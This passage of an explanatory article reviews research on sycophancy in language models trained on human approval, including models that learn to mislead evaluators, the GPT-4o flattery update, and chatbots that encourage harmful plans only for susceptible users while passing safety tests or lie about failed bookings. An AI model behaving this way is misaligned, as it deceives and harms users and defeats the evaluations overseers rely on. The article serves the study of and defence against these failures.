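| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

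The models barely got better at either task.

The result points to weaknesses that evaluators share, because the models had no information about who would evaluate them. In the first experiment, the preferences used in training came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, and the answers misled a separate group of freelancers. Across the three experiments, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people don't account for the averages. Evaluators also spent as long on the reading task as before and slightly longer on the programming task, so they hadn't become lazier.

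There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, evaluators in the reading task were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model's training, compared with 50% for random guessing. People with more time or expertise might be harder to mislead. Second, the reward in the programming task didn't come from people. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because they had noticed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. This imitated human evaluation reasonably well, with scores that correlated 0.59 with human ratings, compared with 0.63 between one human's ratings and another's.

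The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

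OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment of an update that also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

During review, some expert testers thought the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users who tried it liked it. User approval was also part of the training reward, so it was not an independent check on the result.

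### What newer models show

Both cases involve older models. Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) describes a comparison by Kirgis and colleagues in which GPT-4o averaged 1.98 on a sycophancy scale that goes up to 3, and GPT-5 averaged 0.77. Those scores come from the developer interface. In the ChatGPT app, the scores were 1.66 and 0.78.

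That comparison mostly measured open praise. Klem and Peters tested subtler forms of sycophancy, such as softening criticism that a user deserved, in ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Sycophancy was generally more common in the consumer apps than through the developer interfaces, with odds up to 7.6 times as high. In one large exception, DeepSeek was asked about the same conflict from each side and told both people that they were in the right 82% of the time through the developer interface, compared with 43% in the app. Most studies of sycophancy use developer interfaces, so they may often underestimate how much of it ordinary users see.

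Overt flattery has become less common in some models. But none of these tests repeats Wen's, so they don't show whether current models' mistakes are easier or harder for people to catch.

### Singling out susceptible users

A model can exploit one person's weakness only if her feedback rewards something that other people's doesn't and the model can recognise her. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) created both conditions with users simulated by a language model, and repeatedly trained the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct on those users' ratings.

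In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users did, it learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. This second chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because nothing in those tests identified a user as one who rewarded encouragement.

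A simple calculation shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose users approve of replies at these invented rates:

| Reply | Susceptible users (2%) | Other users (98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the harmful plan | 90% | 10% |
| Gives honest advice | 20% | 80% |

Giving everyone honest advice gets 78.8% approval, and encouraging everyone gets 11.6%. A model that encourages only the susceptible users gets 80.2%, so training on approval favours singling them out, though the gain over honest advice is only 1.4 percentage points.

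But this works only if the model can recognise them reliably. Suppose a clue identifies 90% of the susceptible users and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 180 susceptible people and 490 others. Encouraging everyone flagged would gain 126 approvals from the susceptible users and lose 343 from the others, so training would discourage that behaviour.

The experiment probably gave the chatbot much clearer clues about its users than real profiles would. Williams and colleagues had another model write a background for each user, describing susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The chatbot still learned to tell the two groups apart when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility, but the groups' backgrounds still differed systematically. Real people don't fall into two distinct groups, and their profiles often reveal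 little about what sets them apart. However, people tell chatbots things they would never put in a survey.

The researchers also decided in advance that some users would reward harmful encouragement. Their experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist and are recognisable, but not how many there are. They did not run it on real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The chatbot learned to recognise a type of user, which is much easier than predicting a particular person's verdict.

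Some newer models treat vulnerable people worse when instructed to pursue a business's goal. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested 15 models as assistants with goals set by a business, such as selling a more expensive option. Nine open models pushed the goal in 54.1% of replies when told to, compared with 13.9% without a goal. They exploited customers who mentioned distress 6.7 percentage points more often than matched customers who didn't, and customers short of money 10.4 points more often. They exploited customers who knew little about the product slightly less. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. Because the models had instructions to pursue the goal, the experiment can't show whether training on approval caused the behaviour.

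### Does memory make a chatbot more sycophantic?

Chatbots increasingly store information about their users, which they could use to treat each one differently. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 38 US students, who used a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit, where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any wrongdoing.

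| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the user's chat history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The memory profile was a summary of the same chat history, so it contained no extra information about the user. But it came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of the difference. Some models also became more sycophantic after reading conversations that had nothing to do with the user, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini.

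The students also rated how well two of the models had understood their personality, and these ratings were not significantly related to how sycophantic the advice was. The sycophancy therefore doesn't show that the models had worked out what each student wanted to hear, since a model can agree with someone without predicting anything about them.

A second experiment came closer to measuring prediction. The two models explained political topics, and students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Having the student's chat history made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics from it. Students whose politics a model understood very accurately rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views, on a four-point scale, than students whose politics it couldn't infer. This is modest evidence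 that models tailor what they write to views they have inferred.

Memory can also increase sycophancy by storing the wrong things. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked models a related question. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without the conversation switched to the answer the user's misconception implied. For GPT-5.2, the results were:

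| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories stored by Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories stored by MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories stored by Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The commercial memory systems Mem0, MemOS and Zep tend to keep what the user said and lose the chatbot's corrections. When the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the average rate across models with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9% on moral questions. When users had been right, their stored beliefs corrected most of the models' wrong answers on those questions. So the models seem to treat memories as evidence about the answer, which is different from choosing an answer to please someone.

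The moral questions may also exaggerate the problem, because a model could reasonably take a stored moral belief as a sign that the user wants advice based on it. *PersistBench* (2026) avoids this ambiguity with objective questions that never ask for the user's point of view.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether it matters whose profile a model is given, using 14 models and 3,298 messages from invented users. Putting the user's own profile before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The increase from the user's own profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

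The researchers wrote each message to suit a particular user, so the right profile made the message more believable and the wrong one often wouldn't have fitted it. A model might agree more simply because the user's story is consistent, so this result may not show that models use information about the individual.

A better test would have a model write answers for Ana and for Ben, and then have both of them rate all the answers without knowing whom each was for. The number to look at is:

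targeting = judge's approval of wrong answers written for her − her approval of wrong answers written for someone else

A model that exploits only weaknesses that judges share would score about zero, however many people it misled. A positive score would show that the model had learned something about the particular judge that helps its mistakes escape her notice.

### Which countermeasures work?

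Checking answers against the truth is the remedy with the strongest support. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead of predicted approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This only works where developers know the correct answers.

Developers can also penalise agreement directly. Shapira and colleagues prove that subtracting the right amount from the score of replies that endorse a false belief stops training from making those replies more common, while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the example above, the right penalty is 0.5, and agreement stays at 20%. They haven't tested this penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect such replies, which is hard when the endorsement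 is only implied.

General safety measures worked less well against the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Adding ordinary safety examples hardly reduced the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. However, this filtering had a mixed effect on a chatbot that made travel bookings. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began discouraging users from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

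A cruder option is to give approval less weight. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that a chatbot trained heavily on users' "love" reactions started saying goodbye too often, because such reactions often followed friendly farewells. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7% of replies before training, 2.0% after moderate training and 2.8% after aggressive training. Only the aggressively trained version said it repeatedly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes another chatbot with real users, reports that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers stopped training directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

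More varied raters could help with weaknesses that only some people have. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that the choice of raters matters, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the two datasets to see whether the models would differ in the same way. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people are more biased when they rate replies to their own questions, because they hold the misconceptions those questions contain. If so, independent raters would reduce sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

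*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that choosing who rates which items can change what a model learns, even when every rating is honest and everyone does the same amount of work. Having varied raters is therefore not enough to prevent deliberate steering, but assigning items to them at random would prevent it.

Finally, developers can withhold the judge's identity from the model. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who evaluate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Withholding a user's identity is harder because users disclose information about themselves as they talk, but a chatbot doesn't need a user's profile for every question. In Bhattacharjee's tests, including the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points, but by only 3.9 points when a long technical conversation came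 between the profile and the question.

The drawback is that the same information makes a chatbot useful to a particular person. If a user's profile mentions an allergy, the chatbot should take it into account when suggesting recipes, but her belief that allergies are imaginary shouldn't change what it tells her about them.
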